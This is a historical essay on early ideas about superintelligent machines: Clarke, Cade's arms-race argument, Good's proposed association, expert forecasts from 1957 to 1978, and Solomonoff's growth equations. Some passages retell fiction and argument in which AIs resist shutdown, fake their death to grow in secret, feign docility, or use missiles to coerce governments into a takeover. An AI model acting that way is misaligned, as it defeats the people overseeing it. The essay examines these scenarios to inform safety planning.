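Clarke's essay depended on the claim that a computer could think. To support it, he cited *Intelligence in the Universe*, a recent book by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway. They asserted that a general-purpose digital computer can think in every sense of the word, provided that thinking is explicitly defined. Clarke called this condition "the joker". A definition explicit enough for a computer to follow would amount to most of the program, and nobody knew how to write such a program. MacGowan and Ordway had shown at most that the computer itself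 was not the obstacle, as Turing had argued in 1951.

Clarke wanted people to plan society afresh "while we still have some control over the rules", and thought that in a few more years it would be much too late. He expected machines to do almost all work eventually, so he wanted social systems designed for full unemployment, and imagined a basic income from birth. He thought education was the most urgent task. Within fifty years, he wrote, everyone would have to reach "the level of semiliteracy of the average college graduate", or people would be too bored to survive. He also asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines, and suggested a million. Some of this was a joke, but he was serious about the need to plan. He correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player in the world and that people would still play one another. A computer beat the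 world champion in 1997.

These are plans for living with machines that already treat people well. Clarke expected the two societies to live side by side for many centuries, and compared people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who farm successfully inside a modern society whose technology they mostly reject. The Amish can do this because the majority tolerates them and the law protects their land, but Clarke did not discuss how to make sure that machines would tolerate people.

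Clarke knew how things might go wrong. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he and Stanley Kubrick released the same year, a ship's computer turns on the crew when it learns they may disconnect it. The historian Paul Ceruzzi said in an email exchange with the computer scientist Brian Randell (2022) that Good had been a consultant on the film. Near the end of the essay, Clarke retold a story by Fredric Brown in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. It answers "Now there is" after making sure they no longer control its power supply.

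### The arms race argument

In a 1966 book, C. M. Cade gave a reason why governments might not want to use the safeguards that Good's association could have discussed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his argument, which assumes that political leaders will slowly realise that someone can build a machine with superhuman intelligence, and that building it will take a major national effort. Cade inferred that a nation which had paid for such a machine would use it to the full, and so let it make the major decisions of national policy.

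Expense alone does not establish this. Several nations spent huge sums on hydrogen bombs and have never used one in war. A machine that gives good advice is more tempting to use, because a government can consult it every day without destroying anything. Cade was also thinking of machines built by governments, whereas private companies built the leading AI systems of 2026. A government would have to take over such a machine, or buy its services, before handing policy to it.

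Cade then posed a dilemma. If leaders limit the information they give the machine, its political and economic advice will suffer. If they give it everything, Cade wrote, they will have virtually surrendered control of the nation to its judgement. But full access to information does not by itself give the machine control, since a president can show an adviser every secret file and still reject the advice. Cade's conclusion follows only if leaders can no longer tell good advice from bad, or have no time to check it. Both are possible with a machine much cleverer and faster than they are, and leaders may then have little real power even if they keep the formal right to decide.

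Cade then argued that any major nation led by "a superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world. He thought this guaranteed that someone would build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. But national power also depends on people, factories, raw materials and weapons, so a somewhat cleverer government would not be enough to dominate the world. Historically, well-governed small countries have not routinely conquered badly governed large ones. A machine would need a very large lead in intelligence, or a way to turn its intelligence quickly into new weapons or wealth. An intelligence explosion might provide this, but Cade does not mention one in the passage. He also assumed that the machine would work for the nation that built it.

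He concluded from this that the other major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or accept domination by nations that had done so. The pressure would be real, but a nation could instead threaten war if its rival went ahead, rely on an ally's machine, or agree to limits. Since the 1960s, many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have signed a treaty and gone without them. A similar agreement on intelligent machines would be harder to keep if inspectors could not tell a dangerous program from a harmless one.

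The last step, from several machine-led nations to a single authority over the whole Earth, is the weakest. Rivals of similar strength can hold one another in check for a long time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A single authority would result only if one machine got so far ahead that the rest could not resist, or if the machines joined forces.

D. F. Jones used the second possibility in his novel *Colossus*, also from 1966. The United States of North America gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains, where no enemy can reach it. The Soviet Union turns out to have a similar machine, and the two machines demand to communicate with each other. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it, and Colossus ends up ruling the world. Good had hoped in 1962 that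 a merger of this kind would bring peace.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the novel and Cade's book as making the same argument, but people lose control differently in each. Cade's governments give up control of policy because machines govern better. The novel's governments give up control only of their weapons, and the machines then threaten them. The novel's scenario requires builders who make a machine impossible to switch off, but it doesn't require a machine that governs better or rivals who feel forced to copy it. The builders have a sensible reason, since an enemy who knows that retaliation is certain is less likely to attack, but the defences that keep the enemy out also stop the owners from switching the machine off.

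If Cade was even partly right, private discussion would not have been enough, because a country that accepted a burdensome safeguard would worry that its rivals had not. Telling governments how powerful these machines would be might even encourage them to race to build them. In his 1970 paper, Good mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, so he had at least thought about rivalry between states.

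### Could anyone plan for such a machine?

In a 1974 article called *The Ignorance Explosion*, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's claim that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the machine's effects, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible.

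Lukasiewicz's doubt is a problem for Good's story about the power switch, which predicts particular moves. If Good could think of choosing older operators, so could the people writing the rules, and a machine much cleverer than any of them would try something else. The doubt is less of a problem for Good's conclusion. A beginner playing chess against a champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows what the champion is trying to do. People who knew the machine's aims might likewise be able to predict roughly how things would turn out, without foreseeing how it would achieve those aims. The doubt is therefore a reason to work on aims before the machine exists, and to rely less on a list of forbidden moves.

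Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) raises a difficulty for Good's plan to watch the machine's motives. It begins in 1974, when Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that learns to break into other computers and spread to them. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had already featured a program that spreads through a network, but Ryan's program also works out how to make itself more intelligent. It comes to protect itself and gather more computing power, and it fakes its own death so that it can keep growing in secret. Later it turns against people.

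Ryan thus supplied the motive missing from Good's story. A program could have reason to resist being switched off even if it did not fear death, because whatever it is trying to do, it is less likely to succeed once it stops running. It could also have reason to seek more computing power, which will usually help. Not every program would act on these reasons, since it would have to understand its own situation and plan ahead, and its makers might give it an aim that includes stopping when told to.

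A machine that can pretend to be dead can also pretend to be docile, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its aims. A machine with bad aims would also behave well until people could no longer stop it. The novel is fiction, so it is not evidence that a real program would do this, and it makes the deception look easier than it might be. A program would have to understand what people check and make no mistakes while learning to deceive them. It might go through a period when it has a reason to hide its aims but does so badly, and people looking for this might catch it. That would be a reason to start watching early, while machines are still fairly weak.

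### What came of Good's association

Nobody had started the association by 1980. The first organisations that might fit Good's description were the Extropy Institute (1991), whose members were enthusiastic about radical new technology, and the Singularity Institute (2000), which worked directly on the risks of superintelligence.

Part of the reason was probably that Good published his paper in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which Randell was certain had not been on his "personal browsing list". Historians of computing valued the paper for one paragraph about the secret wartime computer Colossus, which Good described without naming. Ceruzzi also remembered the scheme of computer generations, in which a machine would one day say "Cogito ergo sum" by itself and soon afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses. The first article to cite the paper for its discussion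 of ultraintelligent machines seems to date from 2012.

But Clarke had told readers of a mass-market magazine in 1968 that it would soon be too late to plan, and that did not lead to an organisation either. A likelier explanation is that the computers of the 1970s did not alarm people, and that an association would have had little to study except arguments. It might still have been useful. Good, Cade and Ryan found several of the main difficulties by argument or imagination alone, and a group that met regularly might have noticed that Ryan's difficulty undermined Good's remedy.

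Organisations multiplied only much later. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2013 and the founding of the Future of Life Institute to 2014. Governments held their first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 43 years after 1980, when Good had hoped the discussion would be complete.

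## How soon researchers expected human-level machines, 1957–1978

Good's case for preparing early depended on some real chance that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within a few decades. People now tend to remember AI researchers of his time for promising such machines within a few years and failing to deliver. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of their forecasts to the original sources. He concluded that optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated some of the best-known examples.

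### The forecasts

These are the main forecasts from the period, with the dates they imply:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | "In a visible future", machines will handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | None given |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 |
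| 1960 | J. C. R. Licklider, citing an Air Force study group | Machines alone will not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980 | About 1980 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
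| 1965 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" is "more probable than not" | By the end of 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | "Within a generation", "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1992–1997 |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 |
| 1977 | John McCarthy | "I believe it'll take five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 |

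Simon gave no date for his 1957 forecast, but in the same talk he expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. Many early researchers thought that anyone who understood great chess playing would also understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. For someone who believed this, predicting when a computer would become chess champion was close to predicting when a machine would reach human level. But the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little except play chess.

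In 1960 Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, argued for a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. He allowed five years to develop it and fifteen to use it before machines could work alone, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", which made him about as uncertain as McCarthy was in 1977.

McCarthy said his range of "five to 500 years" was so wide because the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He may have been less cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser found no record of the "five to 500 years" line before 1977, so McCarthy may have adopted it only after the earlier hopes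 had failed.

Some researchers were never convinced that human-level machines would come soon. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Minsky added that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" A mobile phone sold in 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704, but nobody had made such a phone as intelligent as a person.

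Claude Shannon, who helped propose the Dartmouth meeting, was also cautious. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks in that time without a breakthrough in brain research. He thought the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face it. He was right about the following twenty years. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they extend the past in a straight line and miss sudden changes.

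### How Good's date moved

Good's 1959 guess assumed that people would complete the work within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. Multiplying and dividing 20 years by 1½ gives a range of about 13 to 30 years. So he thought the artificial brain would probably come between 1972 and 1989 if it came within a century, but he left a considerable chance that it would not.

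In 1962 Good moved the date forward slightly, to 1978. He estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion. He set the figure this high because the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches for receiving signals. He added that he might have overestimated, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

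Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. Part of the change since 1959 may reflect a different target, because a "really useful artificial brain" need not surpass everyone at everything. But in 1962 he was already describing machines that would solve the hardest problems in science, so the move from 1978 to 1994 looks like a real change of mind.

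Good was right to move the date, but he widened his range only slightly, from about 17 years in 1959 to 20 years in 1970. Having to add 16 years to his estimate showed that his method could be wrong by at least that much, so he should probably have allowed for a larger error the second time. McCarthy's range was wide enough to allow for such an error, though it was too wide to help anyone plan.

### What Simon said about jobs

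Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" is probably the most quoted forecast of the period. It comes from a passage about which jobs people would have twenty years later. Simon expected people and machines to divide the work by comparative advantage, each doing the tasks at which its advantage was greatest or its disadvantage smallest. He thought people would keep jobs that required flexible work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some problem-solving and face-to-face services.

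Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at accounts and twice as fast at digging. If there are not enough machines for all the work, their owners will use them for accounts and pay people to dig, even though the machines dig faster. People can therefore keep their jobs in an economy where machines are better at everything.

Simon predicted very capable machines by 1980, and he was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level machines at all, but this reading gives the context too much weight. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, and Simon introduced the famous sentence with the word "technologically" to separate what machines would be able to do from what it would pay to have them do. The context refutes only the common impression that he expected nobody to have any work left.

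Simon was more successful in predicting which work would be hardest to automate. By 2026 machines had made much more progress in mathematics and programming than in manual work on a building site. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, gave a good explanation of why this difference is hard to foresee in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He pointed out that every adult is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, after a lifetime of practice, and so wrongly believes these tasks are simple. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back could follow a few equations because its world was predictable. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist's and back would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet.

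### The quotation that Minsky denied

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

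Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the robot was out of action throughout Darrach's visit because the researchers were changing computers, yet Darrach described watching it hurry from office to office.

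The article's other mistakes support the denial by Minsky and his colleagues. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to a later history it could barely get down a straight corridor. An article this careless is poor evidence for a quotation that Minsky rejected at once, although he and his colleagues had an obvious interest in disowning an embarrassing forecast.

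Minsky also said in the later interview that at the time he had believed in McCarthy's "realism", which put an intelligent system four to four hundred years away. This is harder to accept, because Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had written that he was "convinced" the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. He probably never promised a human-level machine by 1978, but he did expect one far too early.

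Darrach's report that other researchers expected the machine in about 15 years is equally suspect because it comes from the same article. A better source on researchers' views appeared soon afterwards.

### The questionnaire of 1972

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence answered a poll on when to expect human-level machines. Michie reported the results in *Nature* in February 1973, and Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles published what seem to be the same data as a table that year. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

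One survey question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Other questions were about when the field would produce significant industrial benefits, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when the study of the brain would contribute to it.

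These scientists were much less optimistic than Simon, Minsky or the researchers in Darrach's article. The poll did not measure their confidence, so it shows how widely opinions differed but not how uncertain each scientist was. Michie called the answers subjective opinion and said that no objective basis for such forecasts yet existed.

The poll also asked about the risk of an "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs" by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied, all of whom worked in or near the field, called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many people skipped this question, and people who worried about takeover may have been more likely to answer it. The labels are also vague, so two people who both put the risk at 2% might choose different ones. Most respondents also expected success to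 enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. A person can expect a good outcome and still see a substantial risk of a bad one.

The answers strengthen Good's 1970 argument, because 27% of the experts expected a human-level machine within twenty years. That share is not itself the probability of such a machine, since experts can make the same mistake, as these did. But in 1972 it would have been hard to justify a probability far below 1%.

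Michie also took part in a meeting on such dangers at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. The group considered cities whose telephones, electricity, police and banks all depended on connected computer networks. If these networks came to plan and make decisions by themselves, people might depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. The group suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach users how intelligent systems worked.

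*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that the ten participants put off any action by claiming that 1972 was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their research. It calls this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. It was evidently not too early to speculate, since Michie published a poll about machine takeover eight months later. But motives are hard to establish, and a scientist could honestly have thought it was too early to design safeguards.

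### Forecasting products

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked experts about particular products, because they thought machines were still far from human thought. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. The method is meant to let people change their minds without embarrassment and to keep the most famous expert from deciding the result.

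Forty-one AI experts took part. The researchers described some of the results in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine:

| Product | What it would do | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise people by voice, fingerprints or face | Late 1970s |
| Universal game player | Learn a new game by being taught, as a person does | By 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose patients from tests and their answers to questions | About 1980 |
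| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products using sight and touch | About 1980 |
| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions and take orders | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Teach almost as well as a human teacher | Early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming information, connect facts and draw conclusions | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s |
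| Artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers and lungs under computer control | Mid-1980s |

Most of these dates were too early, and the most general products arrived last. Police forces were using computers to match fingerprints by the 1980s. Dictation software for continuous speech did not reach ordinary customers until 1997, and it made many more mistakes than a typist. In 2017 a program called AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi from their rules alone, but it needed millions of practice games, while a person can start playing after a short explanation. A computer tutor that could discuss almost any subject arrived only with the large language models of the 2020s.

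The researchers had good reasons to expect delays. They recognised that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible in the longer term. They also listed unsolved problems that affected several of the products. One was how to give a computer the enormous amount of everyday knowledge it would need to understand ordinary speech. In their example, a car runs over a toy in a driveway, and someone complains that "it" was nicked and had to be repaved. A listener knows that "it" must be the driveway, because people do not repave toys.

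The method itself had problems. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The researchers wanted to give more weight to people who knew more about a product, but real experts tended to rate their own knowledge modestly and novices exaggerated theirs, so almost everyone came out as "moderately expert". Anonymous feedback also cannot correct a mistake that all the participants share, such as underestimating how much knowledge a tutor needs.

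They mostly discussed social effects closer to everyday life than a takeover by machines. They expected machines to displace workers, help governments watch citizens and concentrate decisions among fewer people. People might also have less contact with one another if machines provided conversation and companionship. Because a fast, strong and unpredictable robot could injure someone, they proposed a review board like those for safety and ethics in medicine. AI researchers and legal and political advisers would sit on the board, which could set standards and recommend laws. The proposal was more specific than Good's association for discussing the dangers, and the board could have started with robots that already existed.

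### Why forecasts became rare

After about 1973, experts seldom said in public that they expected human-level machines within a few decades. One large collection of forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Muehlhauser, who examined the collection, found several others that were missing from it.

Funding cuts are the usual explanation for why researchers became more cautious in their predictions. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not do so soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a highly critical report on AI research, which the British government used as the basis for ending its support at all but two universities. The American military's research agency was also cutting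 its AI funding at about this time. Researchers who had to defend their grants had good reason to avoid making more promises they might not keep.

But funding cuts cannot fully explain why the forecasts stopped, because they did not resume when funding recovered. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", largely because of expert systems, and Britain later restored much of the funding it had cut. Even then, most of the excitement was about useful programs for narrow tasks. In 1984, near the peak of the boom, senior researchers held a panel discussion to warn their colleagues against exaggeration. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, feared that disappointed expectations would bring on an "AI Winter".

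A better explanation is that researchers had learned how hard the problem was. Their programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion. A program could do well on a small demonstration but fail on a slightly larger problem, so early successes were a poor guide to how much work remained.

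Michie illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle of McCarthy's: if two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program that tries one arrangement after another soon has too many to check, and a larger board makes the task hopeless. But opposite corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no for a board of any even size. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could find such a helpful description for itself. Until researchers knew how to do that, they could not give a sensible date for human-level machines.

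### How the forecasts turned out

Every forecast in the first table that set a deadline before 2010 failed. A computer became the best chess player about thirty years later than Simon had expected. He also expected machines to be able to do any work by 1980, but none could. The generation Minsky allowed for his forecast ended in the 1990s, and the range Good gave in 1970 ended in 2004. Minsky's 1961 claim is harder to score because he said only that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime, but they had not done so when he died. McCarthy's range runs until 2477, so his forecast could still prove correct.

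The anonymous scientists surveyed in 1972 predicted better than the famous researchers. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the scientists' predictions had not yet been shown wrong. By 2022, fifty years had passed without a human-level machine, so the 32% who had answered between 20 and 50 years were also wrong, though perhaps by only a few years. Only the 42% who had expected a longer wait could still be right. Judging the period by its most famous researchers therefore makes the field seem more overconfident than it was.

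In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found that predicted dates for human-level AI were widely scattered and did not converge over time, and that experts' predictions were not visibly different from those of non-experts. They thought that the Dartmouth proposal would reasonably have seemed the most reliable guide in its day, yet the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, was much closer to the truth. Their findings are a reason to distrust confident claims that human-level AI is far away as well as confident claims that it is near. They therefore do little to weaken Good's argument for preparing, which needed a real chance of early arrival but not an accurate date.

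## Ray Solomonoff's model of accelerating progress, 1985

Ray Solomonoff took part in the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and then worked mainly on a mathematical theory of how to learn from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed the steps he expected between the expert systems of the day and machines far beyond any person. He also wrote two equations for the intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good had argued for in words. Most early forecasters gave a date for human-level machines with little working to support it, but Solomonoff published his, so readers can change his assumptions and recalculate the dates.

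### The milestones

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI begins at Dartmouth | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problems | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same |
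| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought B, the general theory, was the most critical bottleneck. It would have to explain how a machine can learn from data and from its own attempts, devise and test new concepts, and store information in a useful form. Without such a theory, programs had failed at C, self-improvement. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general theory, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields, but it could not find good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff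 also complained that too few people worked on such theories, because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn many bright graduate students into industry.

A Japanese project was then trying to put many expert systems into one very fast computer. Solomonoff thought this might produce something that looked like E even without a general theory. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and people do many of the more interesting things unconsciously. If the unconscious mind works differently, he wrote, adding more expert systems would run into serious limits.

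If "a few years" means three, his more likely range for B puts E between 1995 and 2023. The milestones did not arrive in the order he expected. Large language models reached D in the early 2020s, but there is still no general theory of problem solving of the kind he described for B. The models reached D by learning, which he had called essential because nobody could program in every shade of meaning. Developers found training methods that work without such a theory, so B was not the bottleneck he thought it was.

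Whether E has arrived depends on the field. Programs are now very strong in mathematics and programming, two of the areas Solomonoff cared about most, but they are less dependable in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### The two equations

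Solomonoff's model starts once machines can do a computer scientist's work. It has three quantities besides time, t, in years. The size of the computer science community, people and machines together, is c, which equals 1 at the start, when every member is human. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. The rate of spending on machine scientists is R. At R = 1, one year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

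The first equation is:

dc/dt = Rx

Each year the community grows by the number of machine scientists that the year's money buys. The second equation is:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side is the proportional growth rate of computing power per dollar, so the equation makes that rate proportional to the number of scientists. With twice as many scientists, the price of computing halves in half the time. Solomonoff assumed that the human community by itself halves the price every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

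Cheaper computing buys more scientists, and more scientists make computing cheaper. To see where this leads, divide the first equation by the second, remembering that d(ln x)/dt is the same as (dx/dt)/x. The result is dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). This makes it possible to replace Rx in the first equation:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

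The final R is the growth that spending would produce if computing stayed at its starting price. The other term is the extra growth from research making computing cheaper, and it starts at zero.

Once c is large, its growth is roughly proportional to c², so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Going from 10 to 20 takes about seven months, from 20 to 40 about three and a half, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings fit into about fourteen months, so c becomes infinite at a definite date, like the speed of the machines in David Chalmers's four-year example. If growth were proportional to c instead, every doubling would take the same time and c would never become infinite.

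Solomonoff calculated that the infinity comes after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too long, but not enough to matter in practice. Spending a hundred times as much cuts the wait by a factor of less than five. Any positive rate of spending leads to the infinity eventually, because even a small budget buys a great many machines once they are cheap enough.

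At R = 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years. If the machine scientists didn't speed up research and the price of computing kept halving every four years, growing a hundredfold would take about 30 years. The feedback therefore shortens the process by about 19 years, with most of the growth coming in the last few months.

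Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one occurs in science, it usually means that the equations stop being valid nearby. He claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100, his milestone G, seemed very likely within the eleven years. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend.

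### How he arrived at 2036

To put dates on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his figure for matching the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If prices halve every four years, they fall by a factor of 1,024 in 40 years, so by 2025 one brain-equivalent would cost about $10,000 and all ten thousand about $100 million. At that price, spending $10 million a year gives R = 0.1, and the infinity follows about eleven years later, in 2036.

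These dates apply only to hardware. If people reached milestone E after 2025, everything that followed would be delayed too. Solomonoff expected training the first machine to be very expensive, but he counted on copying it cheaply by transferring its memory to other machines. Developers of present-day AI systems can likewise train a system once and run many copies of it.

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. His price for a brain-equivalent might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which by itself would delay the starting date by about 6 to 13 years. But he might also have overestimated, by at least as much, the size of the machine needed to match the community. He reasoned that a machine whose parts have complete access to each other, like two experts "in the same head", would be more productive than two scientists who can share ideas only by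 talking. He thought the two errors would partly cancel.

Solomonoff's more important error was to greatly underestimate what a computer equivalent to a human brain would cost in 1985. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of that year, cost more than $10 million and could do at most about 1.9 billion calculations a second. The lower end of Nick Bostrom's estimate for the brain is more than 50,000 times that speed, and the figure Hans Moravec gave three years after Solomonoff's paper is about 5,000 times that speed.

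He also greatly underestimated how fast the price of computing would fall. AI chips now cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it costs $30,000, computing power per dollar has doubled about every year and a half since the Cray-2, instead of every four years. The H100 calculates less precisely at that speed, but even at the Cray's precision the doubling time is under two years. The two mistakes roughly cancelled. At that price, $10,000 buys about a third of an H100, or some 300 trillion calculations a second, which is within Bostrom's range for the brain.

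By 2025, hardware cost roughly what Solomonoff had expected, and the largest technology companies were spending far more than $10 million a year on it. At $10 billion a year, R is 100, and his equations reach infinity after about six months. By December 2026, progress showed no sign of approaching infinity. The simplest explanation is that a chip as fast as a brain could not yet do a computer scientist's work, so t = 0 in Solomonoff's model had not arrived when the hardware became affordable.

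### When research gets harder

The second equation is open to a more serious objection, because it implies that the same number of scientists will always produce the same percentage improvement each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Chip density had kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 18 times as many would have doubled the density about every six weeks.

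Solomonoff did not allow for this, but his model is easy to extend. Suppose that progress gets harder as computing improves, so that the second equation becomes:

d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly research gets harder. At β = 0 this is Solomonoff's own equation. At β = 1, every doubling of computing power per dollar means that twice as many scientists are needed to keep up the same rate of progress. Dividing the two equations as before gives:

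c² − 1 = (2R/A) × (x^(1+β) − 1)/(1 + β)

When x is large, c is therefore roughly proportional to x^((1+β)/2). Putting this into the new second equation shows that the growth rate of x is roughly proportional to x^((1−β)/2). If β is below 1, growth speeds up as computing improves, and the infinity survives. If β is exactly 1, growth settles down to an ordinary exponential. If β is above 1, growth gets slower and slower. For R = 0.1 the results are:

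| β | Community grows a hundredfold after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.2 | 14.0 years | 14.6 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 26 years |
| 0.9 | 32 years | 147 years |
| 1 | 36 years | Never |

The infinity has little bearing on what people would experience. Changing β from 0.9 to 1 removes it but delays the hundredfold growth by only about four years, and in either case society would face a scientific community a hundred times the size of its own.

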